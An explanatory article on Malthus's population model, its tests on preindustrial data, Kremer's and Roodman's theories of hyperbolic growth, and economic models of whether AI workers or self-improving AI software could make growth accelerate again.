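# The Malthusian population model in theories of hyperbolic growth and AI

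## Malthus's model of population and income

The Malthusian population model is an economic theory of how population and income per person affect each other. Population grows whenever income per person is above a certain level. The amount of land is fixed, so a larger population has less land per worker, and income falls back to that level. The model is named after Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, and it remains the usual starting point for explaining why living standards rose so little before the Industrial Revolution.

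Growth theorists have since combined Malthus's model with the idea that more people produce more inventions. In the combined model, growth speeds up over time. Some writers on artificial intelligence use it to argue that AI workers, whose numbers could rise as fast as factories can build the hardware, would restart this acceleration or bring back subsistence wages. The strength of their arguments depends partly on how Malthus's original model works and how well it fits the past.

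### The Essay and its revisions

Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* anonymously in 1798 to rebut William Godwin, an English political philosopher, and the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who had both argued that reason and better institutions could go on improving human society without limit. Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, a rate he took from the United States, while food production can at best grow by the same amount every 25 years. He started with Britain's seven million people and enough food for them. After 25 years there would be 14 million people and, on a generous assumption, food for 14 million. After 50 years there would be 28 million people but food for only 21 million. After 225 years, or nine doublings, the ratio of population to food would be 512 to 10.

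Malthus's assumption about food is the weak part of his argument. He based the doubling of population on a real country, but he based the equal steps in food only on his judgment that nobody could reasonably hope for more. His conclusion also follows from a weaker assumption, however. Doubling in 25 years is growth of about 2.8% a year, and an unchecked population growing at that rate will eventually outgrow food that grows at any slower steady rate.

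Since the 512 can never actually be alive, something must limit the population. Malthus used the term "positive checks" for causes that raise the death rate, such as disease, war, exhausting labor and extreme poverty. Preventive checks lower the birth rate, chiefly through late marriage or no marriage, but also through contraception. In 1798 he classed all of these checks as misery or vice. He answered Godwin by arguing that a society that abolished want by sharing its property would also remove the reasons for delaying marriage, and that within a couple of generations the extra children would bring the want back.

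The second edition, published in 1803, was much longer and carried Malthus's name. In it he added a check on population that he counted as neither vice nor misery. He called it moral restraint and defined it narrowly, as putting off marriage from prudence while behaving "strictly" morally in the meantime. In the new preface, he admitted that he was trying to soften some of the harshest conclusions of the earlier book. Moral restraint also changed the theory, because if people can choose to hold births down, they partly determine the income at which population stops growing. According to the short introduction *The Malthusian Trap*, Malthus also allowed in this edition that subsistence income differs between countries. He wrote that for anyone who thought any check on population worse than the poverty it prevented, the poverty of the lower classes was "absolutely irremediable."

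### The model in equations

Modern economists start from a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs:

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population (everyone works) and T is land. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a 1% rise in population raises output by about α%. Land is a fixed factor, meaning an input that investment cannot increase, so T can simply be set at 1. The exponent on land, 1 − α, is also land's share of output if every input earns what it adds at the margin. The symbol γ (gamma) will stand for that share. Dividing output by population gives income per person:

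y = A × p^(α−1) = A / p^γ

Income rises with technology and falls with numbers, and it falls faster the larger γ is.

The other ingredient is Malthus's checks. Births rise with income and deaths fall with it, so there is some income, ȳ, at which the two are equal and population stays constant. This is the Malthusian equilibrium income. Above ȳ, population grows and drags income down. Below ȳ, population shrinks and the survivors have more land each. Either way the population ends at

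p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, then γ is 1/3 and the exponent in the last formula is 3. An invention that raises A by 10% at first raises income per person by 10% too. Births then exceed deaths, and population grows until it is 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 times its old size. At that point income per person is back at ȳ, its level before the invention.

If a plague kills a third of the population, the remaining two-thirds work the same land, and income per person rises by a factor of 1.5^(1/3), or about 14%. Income stays above ȳ only until the population recovers. The standard historical example is the Black Death, which reached England in 1348.

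The equilibrium income ȳ need not be near starvation level. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, derive it from how parents divide their income between themselves and their children. In their version, income settles at the cost of raising a child divided by the fraction of income that parents spend on children, so it does not depend on technology. If a child costs 40 units and parents spend a fifth of their income on children, each adult can afford to raise exactly one child at an income of 200. If customs change so that a decent upbringing costs 60 units, the equilibrium rises to 300.

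Poor hygiene or violence that raises the death rate at every level of income also raises ȳ, because births must then be higher to match deaths, and higher births require higher income. Late marriage raises ȳ too, by reducing births at each level of income. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) lists hygiene, the marriage rate, contraception and violence among the factors that determine ȳ, and all of these varied widely between preindustrial societies.

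### Tests on preindustrial data

If the model is right, countries with better land or technology should have had more people before industrialization, but not richer ones. Ashraf and Galor looked for this pattern across countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Technology that far back is hard to measure, and a large population may itself cause it, so they instead used the number of years since the people of each country took up farming, reasoning that early farmers had a head start in later development. To check that this head start caused denser populations, they used the number of wild plant and animal species suitable for domestication that each region happened to have in prehistory.

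Income estimates for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. Among these, having 1% more years of farming was associated with 1.34% more people per square kilometer and 0.16% higher income. Land that was 1% more productive was associated with 0.58% higher population density and 0.04% higher income. Neither income effect was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is weaker than finding that the effects on income were zero. The margin of error on the farming figure extends to about 0.4%, which would be a noticeable gain in living standards, though well below the central estimate for density. The check with wild species worked only for density, because too few countries have income figures. Those figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and if he filled gaps by assuming that everyone in 1500 was about equally poor, the test would be circular. Ashraf and Galor therefore gave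 less weight to countries with identical income figures, and the effects on income stayed small. This addresses copied figures but can't do much about figures that were bad guesses.

Bouscasse and colleagues compared the real wages of unskilled building workers in England with the country's population, decade by decade, from 1250 to 1870. Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues cut the population in half and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. This is what one would expect from the land side of the model if technology did not change over those three centuries and England moved back and forth along a single curve relating wages to population.

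The curve was also steep. By their estimate, the Black Death killed 32% of the population, and each 1% fall in population between the 1340s and the 1360s raised wages by about 0.7%. At that slope, the plague in the worked example would raise wages by about 33% instead of 14%. The slope equals land's share γ only under the simple production function above. If land and labor are poor substitutes, as some evidence suggests, a slope of 0.7 corresponds to a land share closer to 0.46.

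The effect of income on population growth looks much weaker. A doubling of real income added only 3 to 6 percentage points to population growth per decade. At that rate, a population would take a long time to recover half its losses from a plague, a period called the half-life. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a half-life of 356 years if the number of days people worked stayed constant, and 115 years if they use evidence that days worked fell after the Black Death and later rose. The uncertainty range for the 356-year estimate includes no response of population growth to income, so the estimate shows little more than that recovery was very slow.

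England was not unusual. Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, estimated the speed of adjustment for a wide range of economies from the 11th to the 18th century and found half-lives clustering around 120 years, though Spain's was under 50. Jakob Madsen and colleagues had found shorter half-lives, of one to three decades, in a 2019 study of 17 countries. Deseau attributes the difference to method and to data, since the faster estimates rest on series that Madsen's group interpolated from mixed historical sources. Most other single-country studies also find slow adjustment.

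Some researchers doubt that the checks were working at all by the end. Nicolini (2006), in *Was Malthus Right?*, took yearly English births, deaths and marriages from 1541 to 1840, together with the wages of London laborers, and fitted a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each series depends on the recent past of all the others. Pregnancy helps to separate cause from effect here, because births cannot respond to a change in wages within the same year. Nicolini then traced what followed an unexpected rise in wages of typical size:

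| Period | Deaths over the next ten years | Births over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1541–1640 | down 17% | up 5% |
| 1641–1740 | up 2% | up 11% |
| 1741–1840 | down 2% | down 9% |

The percentages are ten-year totals, as a share of the deaths or births in one normal year. The positive check disappears after 1640. After 1740 the preventive check reverses, and higher wages lead to fewer births.

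The finding about births may be partly due to the use of daily wages. If people were working more days a year, as Bouscasse and colleagues allow, family income was rising while daily pay did not change. With that correction, their Malthusian model accounts for most of the growth in England's population from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. Nicolini's method also detects responses within ten years and could easily miss an effect that takes a century. The disappearance of the positive check is harder to dismiss, because a different technique gives a similar result. *Malthus in Cointegration Space* (Møller and Sharp, 2008) studied England from 1560 to 1760 and found a strong preventive check working through marriage but no significant positive check.

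Møller and Sharp also found that population had a negligible effect on income. This is a more serious objection to Malthus's model, in which a larger population lowers income by putting pressure on land. In a later version, Møller and Sharp (2014) concluded that England had left the Malthusian regime two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. They disagree with Bouscasse and colleagues about the years after 1600, when population grew but wages did not fall as they had before. Bouscasse and colleagues think population growth was still pushing wages down, but productivity growth of about 2% a decade masked the effect. Wages had fallen steeply as population rose in the preceding three centuries, which makes this the more natural reading, but data on wages and population alone cannot settle the question.

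### Slow adjustment and the "iron law of wages"

The half-lives fit poorly with the "iron law" that nineteenth-century writers drew from Malthus's argument, which held that wages always return to subsistence. If a plague raises income by 33% and the half-life is 115 years, income is still about 15% above equilibrium after 115 years and 7% above it after 230. Another plague will probably have arrived by then. Bouscasse and colleagues find that bad shocks kept hitting England's population from the early 14th century until about 1500, so several generations in a row could live well above ȳ even though the model still held.

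Slow adjustment also changes where income comes to rest. If technology improves steadily, population must grow steadily to cancel the gains, and it will do so only if income stays above ȳ. Write e for the response of population growth to income (the extra growth for each unit rise in the logarithm of income). Income then settles where

ln(y/ȳ) = (growth rate of technology) / (γ × e)

When e is small, the gap between wages and ȳ is large. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate a γ of 0.49 and an e of 0.09 per decade for preindustrial England. With these values, technology that improves by 3% a decade keeps wages at about twice ȳ for as long as the improvement lasts, and 6% a decade keeps them at about four times ȳ. These rates are slow by modern standards, but they would be enough to account for golden ages such as Song China or the Dutch Republic, which critics have often cited as refutations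 of Malthus. When the improvement stops, wages fall back over centuries.

Preindustrial income was pulled only weakly toward a level that custom and disease helped to set, and in any given century it might be far from that level, so the claim that it "stayed at subsistence" is too strong. The model is more reliable over longer spans, such as the million years of world population to which the economist Michael Kremer applied it in 1993, because a lag of one or two centuries matters much less over that period than in English history since 1250.

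## How population and ideas produced accelerating growth, and why it stopped

Malthus's model explains why population rises when technology improves, but not why technology improves or why world population has grown faster and faster over thousands of years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot described that acceleration with a single formula and extrapolated it to the point where population becomes infinite.

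### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this curve:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly a constant divided by the number of years left until late 2026, so it doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. If one doubling takes 400 years, the next takes 200 and the one after that takes 100. This is called hyperbolic growth. The percentage growth rate rises with the size of the thing growing, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas exponential growth has a fixed doubling time and stays finite at every date.

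They expected such a curve because humans communicate. Fruit flies in a bottle only compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. But people can cooperate to overcome natural limits, and a larger group may do this better.

The title of their paper put doomsday on Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke about von Foerster's birthday. The fit had an error of 5.5 years either way. The formula did well for three decades, giving 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. It then overshot, giving about 6.9 billion for 2000 against an actual 6.1 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020 against 7.8 billion. When the day came, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and many countries were worried about falling birth rates.

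### Kremer's explanation

Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), gave the acceleration an economic explanation by adding one assumption about inventions to Malthus's model. Ideas are nonrival, which means that any number of people can use one at once, so the cost of inventing it does not depend on how many use it. Suppose each person has the same small chance of inventing something. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. The growth rate of technology is proportional to population:

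growth rate of A = g × p

where g is research productivity per person.

Malthus's model supplies the link back from technology to population. At the Malthusian equilibrium income, a 1% improvement in technology supports 1/(1−α) percent more people. Kremer's simple version assumes that population reaches the new level immediately, so that

growth rate of p = g × p / (1−α) = g × p / γ

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate. The equation also implies that the population becomes infinite at a finite date, because 1/p falls by the same amount every year and must eventually reach zero. The time left is 1 divided by the current growth rate, so a population now growing at 1% a year would become infinite in 100 years.

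This accelerating growth requires labor to be an accumulable input, meaning that its stock rises when output rises. Better technology yields more food, more food supports more people, and more people improve technology faster.

Kremer tested the prediction on 37 periods between 1 million BC and 1990, comparing the growth rate in each period with the population at its start. With population in billions and growth in percent, the coefficient was 0.524 and the R² was 0.92, so population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The intercept was close to zero, as the model requires. For the 1960 population of 3.019 billion, the fitted line gives growth of 0.524 × 3.019 ≈ 1.58% a year. Population would then become infinite 1/0.0158 ≈ 63 years later, in 2023, which is within von Foerster's margin of error.

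Kremer also compared regions that had lost contact. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. If more people produce more inventions, the largest region should have been the most advanced and the most densely populated when European voyages restored contact around 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 |
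|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |

Larger regions had more advanced technology. The Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of the even smaller Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Four regions would fall into this order by chance 1 time in 24.

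That is suggestive, but the regions also differed in the number of wild species suitable for domestication, an obvious rival explanation that Ashraf and Galor used to account for population density in 1500. Kremer's equation also predicts the densities poorly. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if g/γ is more than six times his regression estimate, and even then it predicts 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of the actual figure.

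### When the feedback accelerates

Kremer's simple rule treats every invention as a constant percentage improvement. The economist Charles Jones had objected that this would make growth speed up whenever population rose, which did not happen after the Second World War. He proposed a more general research equation, in which A rises each year by

g × p^ψ × A^φ

Here p is the number of researchers, which in Kremer's model is the whole population. The exponent ψ (psi) is the return to adding researchers. It is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work and above 1 if having more of them lets them specialize. The exponent φ (phi) is the effect of existing technology on new discoveries. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, and negative if people find the easy ideas first, leaving harder ones. Kremer's simple version sets both exponents to 1.

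Dividing by A gives a growth rate of g × p^ψ / A^(1−φ). While income stays at its Malthusian level, A is proportional to p^γ, so the growth rates of technology and population are both proportional to

p^(ψ − γ(1−φ))

Growth accelerates if this exponent is positive, that is, if ψ > γ(1−φ). A small land share γ makes this more likely because each improvement in technology then supports many more researchers, which can outweigh the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

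The condition is fairly easy to meet. If ψ is 1, γ is 1/3 and φ is 0, so that each researcher adds a fixed amount to technology however advanced it already is, the exponent is 2/3 and doubling the population raises the growth rate by 59%. With the land share of 0.49 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for England, the increase is 42%. But the condition can fail if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. Estimates by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for research in the United States since 1930 imply a φ of about −2.1. With ψ at 1 and γ at 1/3, γ(1−φ) is then 1.03, just above ψ, so growth very slightly decelerates. Nobody knows whether ideas were that hard to find in the Bronze Age.

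### The demographic transition

Kremer's simple model assumes that population responds instantly to technology, so it cannot explain why the acceleration ended. In his full model, population adjusts slowly, so income rises further above ȳ as technological progress speeds up. If γ is 1/3 and technology improves by 1% a year, population must grow by 3% a year to keep income constant.

Kremer also assumes, in line with surveys of the evidence, that population growth rises with income in poor societies and falls with income in rich ones. When wages are higher, for instance, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children, especially when women's wages rise relative to men's. Population growth therefore has a maximum. Once holding income constant would require population to grow faster than that maximum, income rises faster, and higher income lowers fertility further. This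 is the demographic transition, after which richer populations have fewer children instead of more. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

Oded Galor and David Weil tried to explain the reversal in a 2000 paper. It became the basis of unified growth theory, which covers the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition in one model. Parents in their model choose how many children to have and how much education to give each. Education is more valuable when technology is changing quickly, because educated workers cope better with new methods. For most of history technology changed slowly, so parents used extra income to raise more children. The growing population gradually sped up invention until education became worthwhile. Parents then had fewer children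 and educated them more, which sped up invention further.

If technology stops improving in a rich society, families stay small in Kremer's model as long as the society stays rich, but in Galor and Weil's model education loses much of its value and larger families could return.

### Growth after the transition

Once births no longer follow output, the research equation gives a very different result. Let population grow at a rate n that does not depend on income. The growth rate of technology, g × p^ψ / A^(1−φ), is constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If φ is below 1, this happens when

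growth rate of A = n × ψ/(1−φ)

This is Jones's result. Models built on it are called semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. A growing population now produces steady growth instead of acceleration. Kremer used the formula to calculate both exponents. If technology grows at 2% a year, population grows at 1% a year, γ is 1/3, and population growth in the Malthusian past was proportional to population, then φ is 0.4 and ψ is 1.2.

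Limited land still slows income growth, so income per person grows at n × (ψ/(1−φ) − γ). When population is growing, this rate is positive exactly when ψ > γ(1−φ), the same condition under which Malthusian growth accelerated. If the condition holds, population growth raises living standards in the long run, even though it leaves less land per person.

American history is hard to reconcile with the formula. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. Jones responds that education and the share of people doing research both rose, which can make up for slower population growth for a long time but not forever. Growth also may not be steady at all. Callum Jones (a different economist), López-Salido and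 Philippon (2026) find in *Is Growth Additive?* that productivity in many countries rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. If so, percentage growth would slowly decline.

Charles Jones considered a shrinking population in a 2022 paper, *The End of Economic Growth?* Fewer researchers produce fewer new ideas each year, and the total number of ideas still to come may be finite. Suppose ψ is 1, φ is 0, technology is now improving by 1% a year and population is shrinking by 1% a year. The yearly additions to technology then also shrink by 1% a year and sum to 0.01/0.01 = 1 times today's level, so technology levels off at twice what it is today. Jones concludes that living standards stagnate while the population dwindles toward zero. His model leaves out land. If the amount of land is fixed, a shrinking population has more of it per person, so incomes could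 keep rising. The larger uncertainty is whether fertility will stay below replacement for centuries.

### Roodman's model

If population no longer follows output, there seems little reason to project the old acceleration forward. Roodman did so as a check on forecasts that assume the steady growth of the past century will continue. He modeled gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form, his equation is

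growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shock

where Y is gross world product, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ allows for depreciation. The feedback exponent B determines how growth responds to size. If B is 0, growth is exponential on average. If B is positive, growth tends to accelerate, and the formula can reach infinity. The shocks also carry forward, so a plague or a lucky invention in one century alters the path of output in every later one.

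Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means that a doubling of world output raises the feedback part of growth by about 46%. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, give or take 16 years, and a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. That probability assumes the model is right, and there are signs that it is wrong. When Roodman fitted the model only to data before 1820 and simulated output for 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

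Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, objected that the model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%, when growth had recently been about 2% a year in the richest economies and 3.5% in the world as a whole. The error arises because the model infers growth from the size of the economy and ignores its recent growth rate. The unadjusted model's median date for growth of 30% a year is 2043. When Davidson forced the model to start from 3.5% growth, the date moved to about 2075, and when he started it from 2%, the date moved to 2110 or later.

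Davidson also objects, more fundamentally, that the model in effect assumes more output still leads to more people, which stopped being true around 1880. Its forecasts would become relevant again only if something else, such as AI workers, took over the former role of population growth, and the model can't predict when that will happen.

Roodman takes the result of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable, not as something that will actually happen. When he added natural resources that production depletes, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

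### The dispute over ancient data

Kremer and Roodman both took most of their early population figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel rejected the claim that the economy's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. He argued that Kremer's regression shows only that growth rates have increased, which was already clear from the Industrial Revolution. Supporting Kremer's theory over its rivals would take evidence that growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, and Garfinkel thinks the data are too poor to provide it.

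Kremer's own table supports this. In the table, population doubles from 7 million to 14 million between 4000 and 3000 BC, growing about 0.07% a year. His fitted line predicts 0.004% for a population of 7 million. Between AD 1 and 1000, population rises from 170 million to 265 million, or about 0.04% a year, which is slower growth even though there were more than 20 times as many people. The line's errors in these early periods hardly affect the R² of 0.92 because they are tiny compared with modern growth rates of 1% or 2%.

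The table shows acceleration over longer spans. Kremer calculates population growth of less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then until AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600. But a jump in the growth rate when farming began, followed by a modest increase later, would produce much the same averages.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the exponent B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0, since any positive value is enough for growth to accelerate toward infinity. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman had also checked whether bad data could be driving his result by raising or lowering all the figures, changing the oldest ones most. The median date at which his model reaches infinity stayed between 2043 and 2050. This check covers ancient figures that are all too high or all too low, but not the possibility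 that the compilers guessed the shape of the curve.

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) suggests that population growth was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BC, accelerated mildly until about 1700, and then switched suddenly to a much steeper hyperbolic curve that fits until 2000. If the earlier curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. The early figures come from a database that Roodman avoided because its compilers filled gaps by interpolation, which may partly explain why early growth looks smooth. The data for the break around 1700 are better.

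The economist Robin Hanson treats all of history as a series of such breaks. *The Great Cycle Rule* summarizes his view that growth was roughly exponential within each era, with a doubling time of about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 67 times faster at the second. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson's pattern includes no mechanism for predicting when the next will happen. Garfinkel thinks growth within each era was more likely irregular than exponential, and stayed below some upper limit.

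Roodman grants that growth may have come in episodes, but he notes that a series of ever-larger jumps also leads toward infinity, and that nobody has found a simple set of equations that produces such jumps. But we would expect a positive estimate of B across the Industrial Revolution whether a feedback had been running for 10,000 years or growth had made one large jump around 1700, and the ancient data are too weak to show which happened. The better argument for the feedback is theoretical. It requires that ideas be nonrival, that labor increase with output, and that ψ exceed γ(1−φ). Labor has not increased with output since the demographic transition.

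## Whether AI labor could restart accelerating growth

Some economists and AI researchers think AI could restart the feedback that Kremer described, because an economy that produces more can build more AI workers. Their argument has four premises:

1. Higher output once increased the number of workers, who then produced more ideas, so growth accelerated.
2. The acceleration ended because the demographic transition cut the link between output and the number of workers.
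3. AI will be able to replace people in both production and research.
4. AI workers are an accumulable input, since a richer economy can build and run more of them.

The argument uses only one part of the Malthusian model, which is that the number of workers grows with output. It requires investors to keep spending part of output on more AI workers, but it doesn't need a birth rate or require income to fall back to a fixed level. Investors could also respond to higher output much faster than parents did. England's population took a century or more to recover half its losses from a plague, but the number of AI workers can grow as fast as companies can build the hardware and supply it with power.

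### Hanson's model

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) adds machine workers to a standard growth model in which each job makes the other jobs more valuable. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs they are best at, and they complement human workers, whose wages rise with output. But computers keep getting cheaper, and once a computer that can do a person's job costs less than the person, investors build as many as they can profitably use, and machines start to replace workers. In a more realistic version, machines take over one type of job at a time.

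In the simple version, output grows at this rate:

(growth of technology + human labor's share × growth of human population + computers' share × rate at which computer prices fall) / (share of inputs that investment cannot increase)

Hanson assumed that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Before machines replace people, human labor has a share of 0.25, computers 0.02, other capital 0.5, and fixed factors the remaining 0.23. Growth is (1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / 0.48, or about 4.3% a year. When machines do all the work, computers take over labor's share, and growth rises to (1% + 0.27 × 35%) / 0.23, or about 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

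Most of this increase comes from the falling price of computers, which now benefits more than a quarter of the economy instead of a fiftieth. If computer prices fell by only 10% a year, growth after the takeover would be about 16%. Hanson also modeled reserving some jobs for people, because customers might value being served by a human. If those jobs kept a share of 0.05, the economy would double every 27 months.

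The 45% is a faster but steady growth rate. To keep his estimate conservative, Hanson assumed that technology and computer prices improve at fixed rates regardless of how the economy grows. He also tried a version in which both improve with accumulated production experience. In that version, growth accelerates without limit once machines have taken over 4% of labor's share. Whether growth accelerates therefore depends largely on how technology responds to a larger economy.

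### Davidson's report

Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30%, the world economy doubles every 2.6 years.

He starts with an extreme case, in which a company announces robots that can do any human job at lower cost. Total labor is then human labor plus robot labor, and anyone can increase it by investing in robots. More ideas produce more output, which pays for more robots, which produce more ideas.

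Davidson reaches the same result from models of modern growth, in which extra capital has diminishing returns. Once everyone has a good laptop, another million laptops add almost nothing because nobody is free to use them. But if AI can also do the work of the laptop's user, investment can keep raising output.

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain." He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that such AI would then cause explosive growth at more than one in three. Multiplying these gives a little over 10%, though an appendix to the same report puts the total at about 30%. AI progress since 2021 is much more relevant to whether such AI will arrive than to how it would affect growth. In a survey of growth forecasters he cites, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person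 would average less than 5% a year up to 2100, but nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI.

### The condition for acceleration

Let K stand for capital and AI workers together, and let γ again be the share of fixed factors. Then

Y = A × K^(1−γ)

If the economy reinvests a constant fraction s of its output and machines don't wear out, K grows at the rate s × Y/K = s × A / K^γ. Technology follows the research equation, with AI workers as the researchers. Their number is proportional to K, so the growth rate of A is proportional to K^ψ / A^(1−φ).

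For growth to keep accelerating, both rates must rise. The growth rate of K rises when A grows more than γ times as fast as K. The growth rate of A rises when A grows less than ψ/(1−φ) times as fast as K. Both can happen at once only if ψ/(1−φ) is larger than γ, or

ψ > γ(1−φ)

This is Kremer's condition again, with reinvestment in place of births.

Bloom and colleagues estimate φ at −2.1, measuring A as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital. With that φ and a ψ of 1, each time productivity doubles, the next 1% improvement takes between eight and nine times as much research. If we round 1−φ to 3, growth accelerates when γ is below 1/3. Davidson uses a γ of 0.1 to allow for land and natural resources, which makes γ(1−φ) equal to 0.3, so growth accelerates. With a γ of 0.4, γ(1−φ) is 1.2 and growth does not accelerate.

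People also count as a fixed factor wherever AI cannot replace them, so today's economy is far from meeting the condition. Capital earns about 40% of income, and Davidson calculates that this share would have to pass 75% in both production and research. The share had risen by only 5% in the previous 20 years.

AI has to replace people in production as well as research. If people still do the producing, output rises only in line with technology, and so does the number of AI researchers that output can pay for. Growth then accelerates only if ψ > 1−φ, and Bloom's estimate falls short of this by a factor of three. Davidson replies that AI researchers would work on automating production too. That is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on robots and factories as well as software.

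Even if the condition is met, explosive growth could take many decades to arrive. Suppose ψ is 1, 1−φ is 3 and γ is 0.1, and output is growing by 3% a year when AI workers take over. With a constant rate of reinvestment, growth would take well over a century to reach 30%. Starting from 10%, it would take about 40 years. For growth to become explosive this century, either the takeover itself would have to raise growth sharply, as cheap computers do in Hanson's model, or research would have to become much more productive than Bloom's figure implies.

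The same condition is relevant to why the earlier acceleration ended. Davidson considered whether it ended because research became harder rather than because births fell. In the models he examined, growth accelerates when labor is accumulable, even if φ is −2, but does not accelerate when labor is not accumulable, even if φ is 0.5. He concludes that the demographic transition was the key factor. But his result for accumulable labor holds only if the share of fixed factors, γ, is small. With the γ of 0.49 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimated for preindustrial England and a φ of −2.1, γ(1−φ) is 1.5, and growth would have slowed even if births had continued to follow output. The demographic transition is enough to explain the end of the acceleration, but harder research may have contributed.

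### Better software on fixed hardware

Building chip factories and power stations takes years, so acceleration could come sooner if AI could achieve it just by improving its own software, with the amount of hardware fixed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the algebra for this case. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can do the work of twice as many researchers, so p is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^ψ / A^(1−φ), and it rises if ψ > 1−φ. This is the earlier condition with γ set to 1.

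A γ of 1 makes the condition much harder to meet, but φ also differs, because software efficiency has improved far more readily than the productivity of the whole economy. Researchers usually report the ratio ψ/(1−φ), which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To meet the condition, this ratio must be above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published central estimates from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calculates that with ratios of 1.2 to 1.9, full automation of AI research would make progress ten times faster within about 18 months, provided that the ratio stayed the same and nothing else slowed progress.

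Tadepalli objects that this way of counting lets quantity make up for any lack of ability, as though enough first-year computer science students could match a star researcher. He separates efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of computing on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people slow the rest of the research, and if only capability improves, the fixed stock of computers is spread over more and more tasks.

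Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio by comparing two growth rates. The computing needed for a given result has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second gives 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he uses the length of task that AI models can complete, which gives 3.45, well above the threshold, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

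Both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The most important input is the speed of efficiency progress, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

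His model counts only the computing that runs AI researchers, but researchers also need computing for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this among the possible bottlenecks, along with computing for training and any research skills that AI lacks. If experiments are essential, ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same experimental hardware would spend much of their time waiting for results.

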